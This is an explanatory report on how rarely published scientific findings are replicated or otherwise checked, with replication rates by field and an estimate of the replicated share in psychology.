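# How many published scientific findings are ever replicated, tested or built upon

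## What counts as a later check on a published finding

A scientific finding is one specific claim that a paper reports as established, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure or that a tax cut raised employment. A paper usually contains several. Tyner and colleagues retested a large sample of published work for *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They listed every claim backed by a statistical result in 200 papers and found 3,066, or about fifteen per paper.

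Publication lets other scientists see a finding but doesn't settle whether it is true. For that, scientists rely heavily on later checks. Someone may repeat the experiment, reanalyse the data, or find problems with the result when trying to build on it.

### What peer review leaves over

Before publication, most journals use peer review, in which an editor sends the manuscript to a few experts who advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers catch only some errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers of the BMJ, a general medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and the training that some of them received in between made little difference. They most often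 caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but more than half of the reviewers who did not reject the paper missed it. In a 1998 experiment recounted in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five.

A careful reader could see those errors in the text. Others are in spreadsheets, analysis code or laboratory work, which reviewers seldom get to see. Siemroth (2024) notes in *Economics peer review* that most economics journals do not require authors to submit data and code with their papers. The situation is similar in medicine, and *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*, written by statisticians, concludes that a reviewer can judge whether a method suits the question but cannot vouch that it was programmed correctly.

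Supplying code doesn't help much if reviewers don't open it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make research easier to verify, reports from experience that only two of 48 reviews mentioned the code supplied with 16 submissions, and those two only praised the effort. An engineer in India told Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), who surveyed 452 professors for *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, that time pressure rules out running submitted code. This is plausible. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a BMJ trial spent about two hours on a manuscript, which is too little time to repeat an experiment.

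Editors who ask for raw data may not get it. *CODECHECK*, a proposal to have someone run a paper's code during peer review, gives the example of Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, an editor who asked 41 authors for their raw data before review. Twenty-one withdrew their manuscripts, and the journal rejected 19 of the other 20. Some of the 21 may have withdrawn for innocent reasons, such as privacy rules, but under the usual procedure reviewers would have received all 41 manuscripts without raw data.

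### The kinds of check

Scientists have never quite agreed on what to call the checks that come later. In the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the organisation, which runs large replication projects, concedes that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. Its current definitions turn on whether the data and the analysis stay the same. Economists often add a third question, whether the new study covers the same population, and Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, sort the rival definitions along those lines. With the looser kinds of contact added at the bottom, the scheme looks like this:

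| Check | Original claim | Data | Method | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | retested | same | same | same |
| Robustness check | retested | same | different analysis | same |
| Direct replication | retested | new | as close as possible | same or different |
| Conceptual replication | retested | new | deliberately different | same or different |
| Extension | replaced by a related claim | new | same or different | usually different |
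| Use in further work | relied on, or assumed | usually new | any | any |
| Citation | mentioned | none needed | none needed | none needed |

A mathematical proof has no data, so a later check means that another mathematician reads it, or that someone writes a formal proof, a version in which a computer can check every step.

For everything else, an invented experiment illustrates what each row can do. Psychologists at one university seat 120 students at messy desks. Half spend five minutes tidying and the other half sit there. Everyone then tries a puzzle that, unknown to them, has no solution, and a research assistant times how long they keep trying. The tidiers last 14 minutes on average and the others 11. The psychologists publish the finding that tidying makes people more persistent.

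A reproduction means running the original analysis again on the original data to see whether the results match. Suppose the psychologists' script scrambled the group labels, so that some tidiers ended up among the sitters. An analyst who writes a new script from the description in the paper will get different averages and can trace the mistake. An analyst who reruns the original script will get 14 and 11 again, and will catch only simpler errors, such as a figure copied wrongly into the paper. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) lists coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as likely causes of discrepancies, and notes that even sceptical readers tend to assume that authors have reported their numbers correctly. A reproduction doesn't test how the data were collected, so if the assistant made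 up the times, the results could still reproduce perfectly. It also requires access to the data, which Miske and colleagues could get for only about a quarter of 600 papers.

A robustness check analyses the same data in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion holds. Say the psychologists dropped eight students who gave up within a minute, on the grounds that they must have misunderstood the task. Keeping them would also have been reasonable. But if all eight were tidiers, putting them back cuts the gap from three minutes to little more than one, which could easily be chance. The finding then depended on that one choice, and readers of the original paper couldn't have known. A robustness check can't rule out bad luck, though. If the more stubborn students happened to land in the tidying group, a gap will probably show up however anyone analyses these 120 people.

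A direct replication tests the same claim on new data, with methods as close to the original as possible. For example, another laboratory recruits 400 students, buys similar desks and uses the same puzzle. Tyner and colleagues also accept existing data that the original study did not use, which matters for research on subjects such as elections. Direct replication is the first check on the list with a good chance of exposing a fluke or a fabrication. It is also independent of the checks above it, since a finding can reproduce exactly and still fail to replicate.

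Making a repeat study "as close as possible" to the original still requires judgement. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered to the claim, and the original authors may not have said.

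A failed replication can mean that the original finding was a false positive, that the replication missed a real effect, or that the effect is real only under conditions nobody has yet identified. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) describes the case of Otto Loewi, whose experiments on frog hearts showed that nerves send signals chemically. Others failed to repeat his result, and for a time so did Loewi. The season turned out to be the reason, since the original experiment used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond much less to the chemical.

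A successful replication can mislead too. In the desk experiment, the students who didn't tidy sat idle for five minutes. Perhaps tidying does nothing and sitting idle makes people less patient. If so, every faithful copy of the experiment will repeat the flaw and seem to confirm the finding. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) makes the general point that agreement between two estimates cannot by itself show whether both studies captured a real effect or both made the same mistake.

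A conceptual replication, which tests the same claim on new data with deliberately different methods, can avoid this problem. For example, office workers might sort the files on their computers while a comparison group does a chore that keeps them equally busy but tidies nothing. The researchers then measure how long each person sticks with a difficult form. If the sorters persist longer, idleness in the comparison group can't explain the difference. If they don't, the original psychologists can easily reply that sorting files is not like tidying a desk.

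Nosek and Errington base their definition of replication on that reply. For them, a study is a replication only if a good result would raise confidence in the earlier claim and a bad result would lower it. Many studies called conceptual replications meet the first condition but not the second, because everyone involved would treat a bad result as, at most, a limit on where the claim applies. Nosek and Errington think the distinction between direct and conceptual replication does more harm than good. Others have found it useful, and *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes an earlier view that direct replications can produce facts while conceptual ones may produce understanding. The labels are hard to avoid in practice, since surveys of replication often sort studies by procedure. But Nosek and Errington's test is a better guide to what a given study can detect, and it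 is harder to pass for the kinds of study further down the table.

An extension tests a related claim, usually in a different setting, such as whether a tidy classroom helps ten-year-olds concentrate. A positive result would slightly support the desk experiment, and a negative one would hardly weaken it, since children differ from students and concentration differs from persistence. Some surveys still count such work as replication. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found one that treated a study of Indian farmers' demand for a water-saving technology as a replication of a study of fertiliser use among pineapple growers in Ghana, apparently because both were about farmers learning from one another. They argue for a much narrower category, which they call policing replication, that requires the new paper to challenge the old one directly and address it in the title or abstract.

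Later work can use a published finding in many ways. In dependent use, the later work's own result would fail or change if the earlier finding were false. Suppose a study finds that tidying their desks makes students more persistent. Another psychologist, who wants to know whether persistent students learn more vocabulary, then has half of a class tidy their desks to make them persistent. If tidying does nothing, the two halves should learn about equally many words. That result is ambiguous evidence against the earlier finding, and the psychologist may well conclude that persistence doesn't help with vocabulary, or that the class was too small, without ever doubting that tidying makes students persistent.

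Careful researchers guard against this by repeating the earlier experiment first, and many of the professors who answered Chakravorti and colleagues said they do so before extending other people's work. Such a repeat can be as good a test as a published replication, but if it fails and the laboratory moves on without reporting it, readers of the original paper learn nothing. Many uses of a finding also don't depend on its being true. A designer who cites the desk experiment to support a tidier classroom, but would have designed the same classroom without it, has no way of discovering that the experiment was wrong.

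The last category is citation, a reference in one paper to another. An article on open-plan offices might cite the desk experiment, along with six other papers, to support a remark that surroundings affect motivation. The citation alone doesn't expose any errors, and readers can't tell from it whether the people who wrote the article tested the finding or even read past the abstract.

### Two different replication rates

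The term "replication rate" is used for two different percentages. The replication-paper share is the percentage of published papers that replicate earlier work. The replicated share is the percentage of published papers or findings that at least one later study has tried to replicate, successfully or not. Ankel-Peters and colleagues say that confusion between the two, along with loose definitions of replication itself, explains why published estimates for economics alone range from 0.1% to 60%.

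The two can differ a great deal. Imagine a field with 1,000 papers, ten of which are replications of others in the same thousand. The replication-paper share is 1%. If all ten retest the same famous paper, the replicated share is 0.1%. If each of them retests ten different papers, with no overlap, it is 10%. In general, as long as the replications and their targets come from the same set of papers:

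replicated share = replication-paper share × (papers retested per replication) ÷ (replications per retested paper)

The share of papers that have been replicated also grows with time, because a paper from last year has had little chance to attract a replication. The share of papers that are themselves replications doesn't grow this way, since that status is fixed at publication. Counting replicated papers makes the literature look better tested than counting replicated findings would, because a paper with fifteen claims counts as replicated once someone has retested one of them.

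With strict definitions, the overall rates that Ankel-Peters and colleagues review for economics are below 10%, whichever of the two a survey measured. If other fields are similar, most findings are never directly checked, and any errors in them will be found only when people use the findings, if at all. Some scientists openly rely on this. *Guidelines for writing and reviewing software in computer algebra* (2025) accepts that reviewers won't check every line of code, and expresses the hope that other people will find most bugs as they reuse the code and reimplement the algorithms.

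Research by AI systems has made it more urgent to know how much later use of a finding can do to catch errors. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe setting groups of AI agents to work on several areas of theory. Within weeks they had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review.

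## How often published papers are replications

In most fields where researchers have counted, fewer than 3% of published papers are replications, and in several fields the share is well below 1%. Researchers usually search a database for words such as "replication", then read the results and discard papers that aren't replications. The counts are rough and depend heavily on where researchers look for the words and what they accept as a replication. Recent estimates for psychology alone range from 0.2% to nearly 20%.

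### Psychology

The best-known estimate is that about 1% of psychology papers are replications. *Replications in Psychology Research* (Makel, Plucker and Hegarty, 2012) searched everything published since 1900 in the 100 psychology journals with the highest five-year impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles). About 1.6% of the articles used the term "replication". From a closer look at 500 random articles, it concluded that only 68% of those using the term were actual replications, which lowered the share to 1.07%.

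*The Prevalence of Direct Replication Articles in Top-Ranking Psychology Journals* (Clarke and colleagues, 2024) used a keyword search and manual checking to find 169 replications among 84,834 articles from 2010 to 2021, or 0.2%. Of the 88 journals in the final sample, 54 published none.

Replication probably didn't collapse while psychologists were arguing about their replication crisis. Clarke and colleagues counted only direct replications, and only where the replication was one of the article's main contributions, whereas Makel and colleagues also accepted conceptual replications. *Psychology, replication & beyond* reports that 18% of the replications Makel and colleagues found were direct. Applied to their overall rate of 1.07%, that gives 0.19%, almost exactly the later figure from Clarke and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since the two teams covered different periods and used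 different rules, but there is no sign of a decline.

Katherine Corker, who reviewed the Clarke paper for a journal and later posted her review on PREreview, worried that casual readers would think the 0.2% figure covered all direct replications. The figure excludes replications that are a secondary part of a longer paper and experiments that authors repeat within a single article.

For *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021) read a random sample of articles from a pool of over 1,300 journals instead of searching by keyword. Of the 188 articles that analysed data, ten claimed to include a replication, or 5%, with a margin of error from 3% to 8%.

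The highest recent figure comes from *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* (2026), which also started from articles rather than search results. Nearly 20% of 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 used "replication" or a variant to describe an aim of the study, a copied method or a second look at an earlier finding. This definition is broad, since a psychologist who copies a procedure to ask a new question isn't testing the earlier claim. The paper also found that searching databases for forms of "replicate" misses over 80% of these articles, because databases hold few details about each one. A search would therefore count under 4% of all articles as replications, which is much closer to the older counts.

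### Economics

In *Replication studies in economics* (2019), Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues found 130 replications among 126,505 papers (0.1%) in the top 50 economics journals from 1974 to 2014. They ranked papers by how often, and where, words such as "comment", "revisit" and "reappraisal" appeared, then examined the 100 highest-ranked in each journal. They counted both reanalyses of the original data and studies with new data as replications.

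Ankel-Peters and colleagues searched 42 of the top 50 journals from 2010 to 2020 for policing replications, which openly challenge a named paper. They found 259 among 29,682 papers, or 0.9%.

The share is almost nine times as high despite the stricter-sounding definition, which all but nine of the 130 earlier replications would also have met. A more thorough search probably explains much of the difference. Ankel-Peters and colleagues read the abstracts of all 2,787 papers that cited another paper in the title or abstract or contained one of a few keywords, and counted doubtful cases as replications. An increase in replication is a less likely explanation. In the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's leading journals, comments on earlier papers fell from 10 to 20% of all papers in the 1980s and 1990s to only 2 to 3% in recent years. Many of the older comments were theoretical, but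 empirical comments have declined too, even as the journal has published more empirical work.

Replications in economics are also concentrated in a few journals and fields. The *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*, which has a section for replications, published almost half of the 259 replications. Thirty of the 42 journals published fewer than five each in eleven years. Most of the replications were in macroeconomics, finance and behavioural economics, and very few were in development, health, labour or environmental economics.

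### Other fields

In education research, 0.13% of published papers are replications, according to a survey of the 100 top-ranked education journals that Fabry and Fischer (2015) cite in *Replication*. Of those journals, 43 had published no replications. More than half of the replications that did appear were by researchers repeating their own work.

The lowest figure comes from ecology and evolution. *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* (Kelly, 2019) searched the introductions and discussions of 38,730 open-access papers by computer for sentences containing a form of "replicate". Nine papers, or 0.023%, claimed to replicate an earlier study. Kelly excluded studies that repeated earlier work on a different species, which ecologists do often. An earlier survey of three behavioural ecology journals classed 25 to 34% of papers as partial or conceptual replications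 and found no exact ones. Kelly's search could also find conceptual replications, but it would have missed any that didn't use the word.

Ecologists think replication is much more common than Kelly's figure suggests. Fraser, Barnett and colleagues (2020) surveyed ecologists at two conferences for *The role of replication studies in ecology*, and the median guess was that 10% of studies in the field have been replicated. This isn't directly comparable with Kelly's figure, which counts replication papers rather than the studies they retest. But for both numbers to be right, Kelly's nine papers would have had to retest more than 400 others each, on average.

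In laboratory biomedicine, the number of published replications is a poor guide to how often scientists repeat experiments. Kelly found one replication among 3,343 papers in *PeerJ*, a journal that covers the biological sciences broadly, but such counts miss the unpublished repeats that scientists run before building on a result. IFP, a US think tank, notes that when these repeats fail, junior researchers often assume the mistake was theirs. Fraser and colleagues recount a study from the late 1980s in which two sociologists, Mulkay and Gilbert, interviewed biochemists. Most said they didn't repeat other people's experiments, yet all claimed that others had repeated theirs. Mulkay and Gilbert concluded that the biochemists counted only exact copies when describing their own habits, but included variations and extensions when describing how others had treated their work.

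Three studies from 2026 counted replications in parts of computer science. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.5% of papers in five computing education journals and conferences were replications. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) found only 24 replications of studies on how people deal with passwords, phishing and the like, at 13 publication venues over ten years. All 24 changed the method, the population or both. In data visualisation research, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, searched a collection of 6,253 papers. Including replications they already knew about, they identified about 41, or 0.7%.

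| Field | Source | Years | Replications | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Makel and colleagues | since 1900 | estimated from a sample | 1.07% | direct or conceptual |
| Psychology | Clarke and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 169 of 84,834 | 0.2% | direct, and a main point of the article |
| Psychology | Hardwicke and colleagues | 2014–2017 | 10 of 188 | 5% | any claim to include a replication |
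| Economics | Mueller-Langer and colleagues | 1974–2014 | 130 of 126,505 | 0.1% | reanalysis or new data |
| Economics | Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 2010–2020 | 259 of 29,682 | 0.9% | open challenge to a named paper |
| Education | Fabry and Fischer | all issues | 221 of 164,589 | 0.13% | direct or conceptual |
| Ecology and evolution | Kelly | to 2017 | 9 of 38,730 | 0.023% | claims to repeat a study on the same species |
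| Computing education | Garcia and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 63 of 2,516 | 2.5% | similar aims and methods to an earlier study |
| Visualisation | Liang and colleagues | 1986–2026 | about 41 of 6,253 | 0.7% | same or similar question, with results compared |

These figures don't show which fields replicate more. The figure for computing education may be higher than the one for psychology partly because Garcia and colleagues searched the full text of every paper, which finds replications that titles and abstracts don't mention.

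### What keyword searches get wrong

Liang and colleagues measured how many replications a keyword search can miss. They had already collected replications by following references from papers they knew, and 27 of these were in the database they planned to search. A search of its titles and abstracts for forms of seven words, including "replicate", "reproduce", "revisit" and "reassess", found 14 of the 27. Twelve of the 13 it missed had none of these words in the title or abstract, and only the main text showed that they were replications.

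A replication is often a small part of a paper about something else. *Reproducibility in Cognitive Hearing Research* describes how researchers commonly include one or two conditions from an earlier experiment to check that the basic effect is there before they go on to their own question. If the effect appears, it may get a sentence or two in the results and no mention in the abstract, so a count of replication papers will usually miss it.

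Searches also return many papers that aren't replications. Ecologists "replicate" a treatment by applying it to several plots, geneticists write about replicated DNA sequences, and authors in every field end by calling for replication of their results. In the visualisation database, 46 papers contained a form of "replicate", and 19 were replications. For "reproduce", four of 65 papers were. Mack and colleagues also searched for "repeat" and had to narrow 1,232 papers to 24. Garcia and colleagues found a form of "replicate" in 645 papers, about a quarter of everything published in their five venues, but only a tenth of the 645 were replications.

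A raw count of search hits will therefore include some papers that aren't replications and miss some that are, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Kobrock and Roettger, in *Assessing the replication landscape in experimental linguistics*, searched more than 50,000 articles in 98 journals and found that the median rate of mentioning a form of "replicate" was 1.7%. They then inspected 274 papers by hand, since they couldn't determine from the word alone how many were replications.

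A replication almost always cites its target, so one way to look for replications of a finding is to search the papers that cite it. But a person or program still has to read those papers, because replications are only a small fraction of most papers' citations, according to *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (2023), and they also cite papers that they don't replicate.

Even researchers who read the papers must judge what counts as a replication. Mack and colleagues found that some papers with "Replication" in the title failed a strict test because their authors never stated a research question in common with the original study, so they relaxed the test to include them. The older surveys collected in *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* show how much such choices can change the result. One found no replications among 362 psychology articles. Another examined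 the first three 1993 issues of a leading social psychology journal and classed 33 of 42 papers as direct or conceptual replications.

Definitions also change when researchers cite each other's figures. Kelly gives Makel and colleagues' 1% as the share of partial replications. Fraser and colleagues give it as the share of direct replications, although about four fifths of the replications behind that figure were conceptual.

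### Fields that require a second test

In a few areas of research, such as human genetics, a result normally needs a second test before researchers accept it. In a genome-wide association study, geneticists compare people with and without a disease at perhaps a million points in their DNA, looking for variants that are more common in one group. At the ordinary 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50,000 variants with no connection to the disease would pass by chance. After many reported links between single genes and diseases failed to replicate, geneticists adopted a far stricter threshold, usually five in 100 million, and leading journals came to expect authors to confirm their main results in a separate group of people.

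Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug works through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the Food and Drug Administration generally took the plural to mean at least two trials, though it often accepted a single trial backed by other evidence. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

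In these areas, journals can refuse to publish a finding, and regulators can refuse to approve a drug, until researchers produce a second result. The researchers themselves may be no more sceptical than psychologists or ecologists. False positives are also easy to foresee when a study tests a million genetic variants, and they have serious consequences when doctors prescribe a drug that doesn't work. Ecologists face no comparable requirement, and few people outside ecology will notice if a published result about frogs was due to chance.

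A count of replication papers would miss most of this testing, because the second genetic sample is normally reported in the same paper as the first, and a company's two trials each count as original research. The same people often do both tests, so the second protects well against chance results but less well against flawed methods or a dishonest researcher.

### Journal policies and the trend

Most journals have no such requirement, and some editors have been openly hostile to replication. In a survey quoted by Fraser and colleagues, one natural science editor said "it is a stupid thing to make the same work again". *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* reports that 12% of 51 social psychology journals welcomed replications in their author guidelines in 2015 and 25% in 2022. In both years, most of the guidelines didn't mention replications. In economics, 79% of the editors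 who answered Ankel-Peters and colleagues said they publish policing replications of papers from their own journal, but only 17% of the journals say on their websites that they consider replications or comments.

Journals that invite replications publish more of them. In Clarke and colleagues' sample, the 31% of journals with a stated policy of considering replications were 7.85 times as likely as the rest to publish direct replication articles. Some of that difference may exist because editors who already like replications are more likely to write such a policy. The computing cases are slightly stronger evidence that invitations have an effect, because the timing is known. The journal *Computer Science Education* devoted a special issue to replications in 2022 and published four that year, among 19 papers, compared with two in the other six years from 2019 to 2025. In usable security, 11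 of the 24 replications appeared at SOUPS, a symposium that has explicitly asked for them since 2017.

Even journals that invite replications may receive few. The *Journal of Political Economy* ran a section called "Confirmations and Contradictions" until 1999, and closed it because too few economists sent anything in. Researchers also carry out replications that they can't publish. Garcia and colleagues describe a 2016 survey of 73 computing education researchers in which 18% had published a replication and another 19% had tried to publish one and failed.

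All this has not clearly raised the share of papers that are replications. Makel and colleagues found that psychologists had been publishing replications at an increasing rate in recent decades, but the evidence for the years after 2010 is weaker. Clarke's team reported in an early conference abstract, *The Prevalence of Replications in Psychology*, that direct replications had increased over time, but in their 2024 paper they called the increase small and only suggestive. In computing education, researchers repeated an earlier survey with the same search term and five venues, and found that the share of replications went from 2.38% in 2009–2018 to 2.50% in 2019–2025. The later period produced 63 replications, compared with the 60 expected at the earlier rate.

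## How many findings anyone has tried to replicate

Two surveys in economics searched later work for attempts to replicate a fixed set of published papers. Between 0% and 60% of the papers had one, depending on what counts as an attempt. In psychology, by a rough calculation, about 0.3% of papers ever receive a direct replication, and perhaps 1 to 7% receive a replication of any kind.

### Two surveys in economics

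Berry, Coffman and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics*, started with the 70 empirical papers in the 2010 volume of the *American Economic Review*, leaving out comments and conference papers. They read 1,546 papers in the top 200 economics journals that had cited one of the 70 by June 2016, and counted a citing paper as a replication if its results bore directly on whether the original was right. Fifty-two of the citing papers (3.4%) were replications, and they covered 20 of the 70 originals (28.6%). Another 22 originals had no replication but did have a robustness test or an extension, so 42 (60%) had at least one of the three.

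Eleven of the 20 replicated papers had a single replication, while five had five or more. Just over half of the papers in behavioural and experimental economics had at least one replication, compared with 12 to 33% in other fields. The share of papers with a replication rose steadily from 2010 to 2016, so a count made today would probably be higher.

Almost none of the 1,546 citing papers count as replications under stricter definitions. None simply reran the original analysis on the original data, and only two applied it to new data from the same population. Ankel-Peters and colleagues read the abstracts of the 52 replications and found only one that openly challenged the original paper.

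One of the other 51 is the study of Indian farmers and a water-saving technology, which Berry and colleagues matched with Conley and Udry's 2010 paper on Ghanaian pineapple growers. The Indian study used different data from a different population and wasn't designed to challenge the older paper, so it isn't a replication under any strict definition. It counts under a broad one because it also tested whether farmers learn from one another about a new technology.

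| What counts as a follow-up | Papers with at least one, of 70 | Share | Does the Indian study count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis rerun on the original data | 0 | 0% | no |
| Open challenge to the original in the title or abstract | 1 | 1.4% | no |
| Original analysis applied to new data from the same population | 1 or 2 | 1.4–2.9% | no |
| Results that bear directly on whether the original was right | 20 | 28.6% | yes |
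| Any replication, robustness test or extension | 42 | 60% | yes |

The other survey covered far more papers and found much lower rates. Sukhtankar, in *Replications in Development Economics*, looked for replications of 1,138 empirical papers published in ten leading journals between 2000 and 2015. The main method was to search the papers citing each one for forms of the word "replicate" and then read the abstracts and introductions of the matches. The search found published replications of 37 papers (3.3%). Including working papers, which economists circulate before or instead of publishing in a journal, raised the number to 71 (6.2%). The rate was higher for randomised trials, at 15 of 120 (12.5%), although a single paper that reanalysed several trials accounts for five of the 15.

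More than three quarters of these follow-ups reanalysed the original data with different methods, which makes them robustness checks. About 37% applied the original approach in a new setting, and none drew a new sample from the same population. So about 26 follow-ups tested a finding on new data, covering roughly 2% of the 1,138 papers.

Sukhtankar gives two reasons for finding a much lower rate than Berry and colleagues did. The definition of replication was narrower, and the search mostly caught papers that call themselves replications, which economists avoid doing if they want their work to look original. The comparison by Ankel-Peters and colleagues supports this. When they applied their own definition to the published replications in both surveys, the rates were 1.4% (a single paper) for Berry and colleagues and 2.6% for Sukhtankar.

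### Estimating the replicated share in psychology

Psychologists have mostly counted replication papers, so estimating how many papers have been the target of one takes some arithmetic. The simple formula for converting one rate into the other works when replications and their targets come from the same set of papers. In practice, replications appear years after their targets, when the literature has usually grown, so the formula needs one more term:

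replicated share = s × (t ÷ r) × (1 + g)^L

Here, s is the share of papers that are replications, t is the number of earlier papers each replication tests, and r is the number of replications each replicated paper receives. The literature grows at rate g per year, and L is the average number of years between a paper and its replication.

The last term accounts for growth in the number of papers published each year. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers in 2015 and grew by 5% a year, so that it published 1,407 in 2022. If 0.2% of the 2022 papers each replicated a different paper from 2015, there would be about 2.8 replications, covering 0.28% of the 2015 papers.

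The FORRT Replication Database, a collection of mostly psychological replications, gives a rough value for t ÷ r. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and mainstreaming replications in the social, cognitive, and behavioral sciences*, report that it covered 1,118 original articles and 1,137 replication reports in February 2025. The ratio of originals to replications, which equals t ÷ r, was therefore very close to 1. Some replications test several findings at once, but in this database that happens to be offset by findings that were tested more than once. Röseler, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *The Replication Database*, mention one study that tested 78 published correlations on a single sample, and projects in which many laboratories tested the same finding.

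| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.2% | measured: direct replications in leading psychology journals, 2010–2021 |
| t ÷ r | 1 | assumed to match the FORRT database, which is not a random sample |
| g | 5% a year | assumed |
| L | 7 years | assumed, based on economics |
| Replicated share | 0.28% | calculated |

The value for L comes from Mueller-Langer and colleagues, who found an average lag of 6.7 years for papers in the top five economics journals and 3.6 years for papers in other leading journals.

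Changing the assumptions changes the share, but it stays below 1%. If each replication tests one paper and each replicated paper receives 2.6 replications, as in the survey by Berry and colleagues, the share falls to 0.11%. If each replication tests three papers and no paper is tested more than once, it rises to 0.84%. The definition of replication matters more. Starting from the 1.07% that Makel and colleagues found, which includes conceptual replications, gives 1.5%. Starting from the 5% of articles that claimed to include any kind of replication, in the small sample that Hardwicke and colleagues read, gives 7%.

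The formula also assumes that psychologists keep publishing replications at the same rate, and that replications and their targets appear in the same set of journals. The second assumption is doubtful, since less famous journals publish replications of papers from famous ones. Economics allows a rough check, because Ankel-Peters and colleagues used one definition to measure both the share of papers that replicate an earlier one and the share that are replicated. In their data, 0.9% of papers openly challenged an earlier one. From that figure, the formula predicts that about 1.2% of papers are replicated. The measured shares, among papers from leading journals, were 1.4% and 2.6%. The formula seems to get the order of magnitude right, though its estimates may be somewhat low for prominent journals.

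All these percentages are shares of papers. If a typical psychology paper makes fifteen claims, as in the sample that Tyner and colleagues examined, and a replication retests one of them, then replication attempts on 0.28% of papers retest only about one finding in 5,000.

### The FORRT databases

Readers can check whether anyone has tried to replicate a particular study by searching a group of linked databases from FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training. The oldest is the FORRT Replication Database (FReD), which Lukas Röseler started in 2022. According to the 2024 data paper by Röseler, Kaiser and colleagues, contributors imported results from large replication projects and existing public lists, and added other replications one at a time through an online form or shared spreadsheet. Each row pairs an original result with a test of it and can include effect sizes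 and sample sizes. The core team checks new submissions.

FReD had 1,239 rows in 2024. The study of 78 correlations fills 78 of them, and when many laboratories test one finding, each can have its own row, so the row count isn't the number of replicated findings. In May 2026, *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026) reported over 1,000 coded and validated replications.

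FReD's successor is the FORRT Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts (FLoRA). It also includes reanalyses of the original data but leaves out effect sizes and other statistics, so it can cover any field and grow faster. According to FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, a replication qualifies only if it names the study it targets, tests a central claim of that study, and presents itself as a replication before reporting its results.

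In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler explain how they find entries for FLoRA. A program searches the titles and abstracts in two large catalogues of research, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, for papers described as replications. Software that includes a language model then checks whether each paper is one, identifies the original study, and extracts the sentence that reports the outcome. Two people check every entry, and a project leader settles disagreements. When the paper was written, FLoRA held over 2,100 pairs of studies, and another 1,000 were waiting for human checks.

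In August 2026, FORRT's Replication Atlas, a search page, had 2,431 studies with at least one recorded replication attempt. *Browse the FLoRA Replication Atlas* advertised a larger number, 4,406 original findings, each paired with the attempts on record for it, but *Browse by replication outcome* listed 1,975 of them as having no replication on record. Many of these 1,975 are themselves replications. For example, *Studies with no replication on record* includes "Lost in the mall again", a 2023 replication of a well-known experiment on false memories.

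FLoRA's maintainers say it is neither comprehensive nor representative. The search misses replications that don't identify themselves in the title or abstract, and those may be common, since a similar search by Liang and colleagues missed almost half of the replications they already knew about. Coverage also depends on which fields and languages volunteers have worked on. Hartmann and colleagues avoid using FReD to draw conclusions about whole fields because, they say, the people who built it began with famous studies.

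The databases therefore can't show what share of findings has been replicated, but the Atlas is small compared with the psychology literature. Clarke and colleagues' survey of leading psychology journals covered 84,834 articles from only twelve years. Even if all of the Atlas's 2,431 studies were among those articles, they would make up less than 3%. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo say that replicability is unknown for over 95% of psychological research. They don't explain in the abstract how they derived this figure, but it is consistent with all the estimates above except the highest, and most of those estimates would put it above 98%.

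### Which findings get chosen

Researchers mostly replicate well-known papers. In Sukhtankar's survey, replicated papers had an average of 833 citations on Google Scholar, compared with 232 for the others. The replication could have caused some of those citations, since a public dispute draws attention to the original. Mueller-Langer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting citations only up to the year before the replication appeared. They compared 130 replicated economics articles with other articles from the same journal issues, and still found that highly cited articles were more likely to be replicated, as were articles by economists at leading universities.

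Every paper in the survey by Berry and colleagues with more than 100 citations in the Web of Science, a citation database, had at least one replication. They conclude that economists do a better job of replicating important results. This may be partly because economists work with important findings more often, even if they don't single them out for replication. If each citing paper has the same 3.4% chance of containing a replication, a paper with five citing papers has a 16% chance of at least one replication, and a paper with 50 has an 82% chance.

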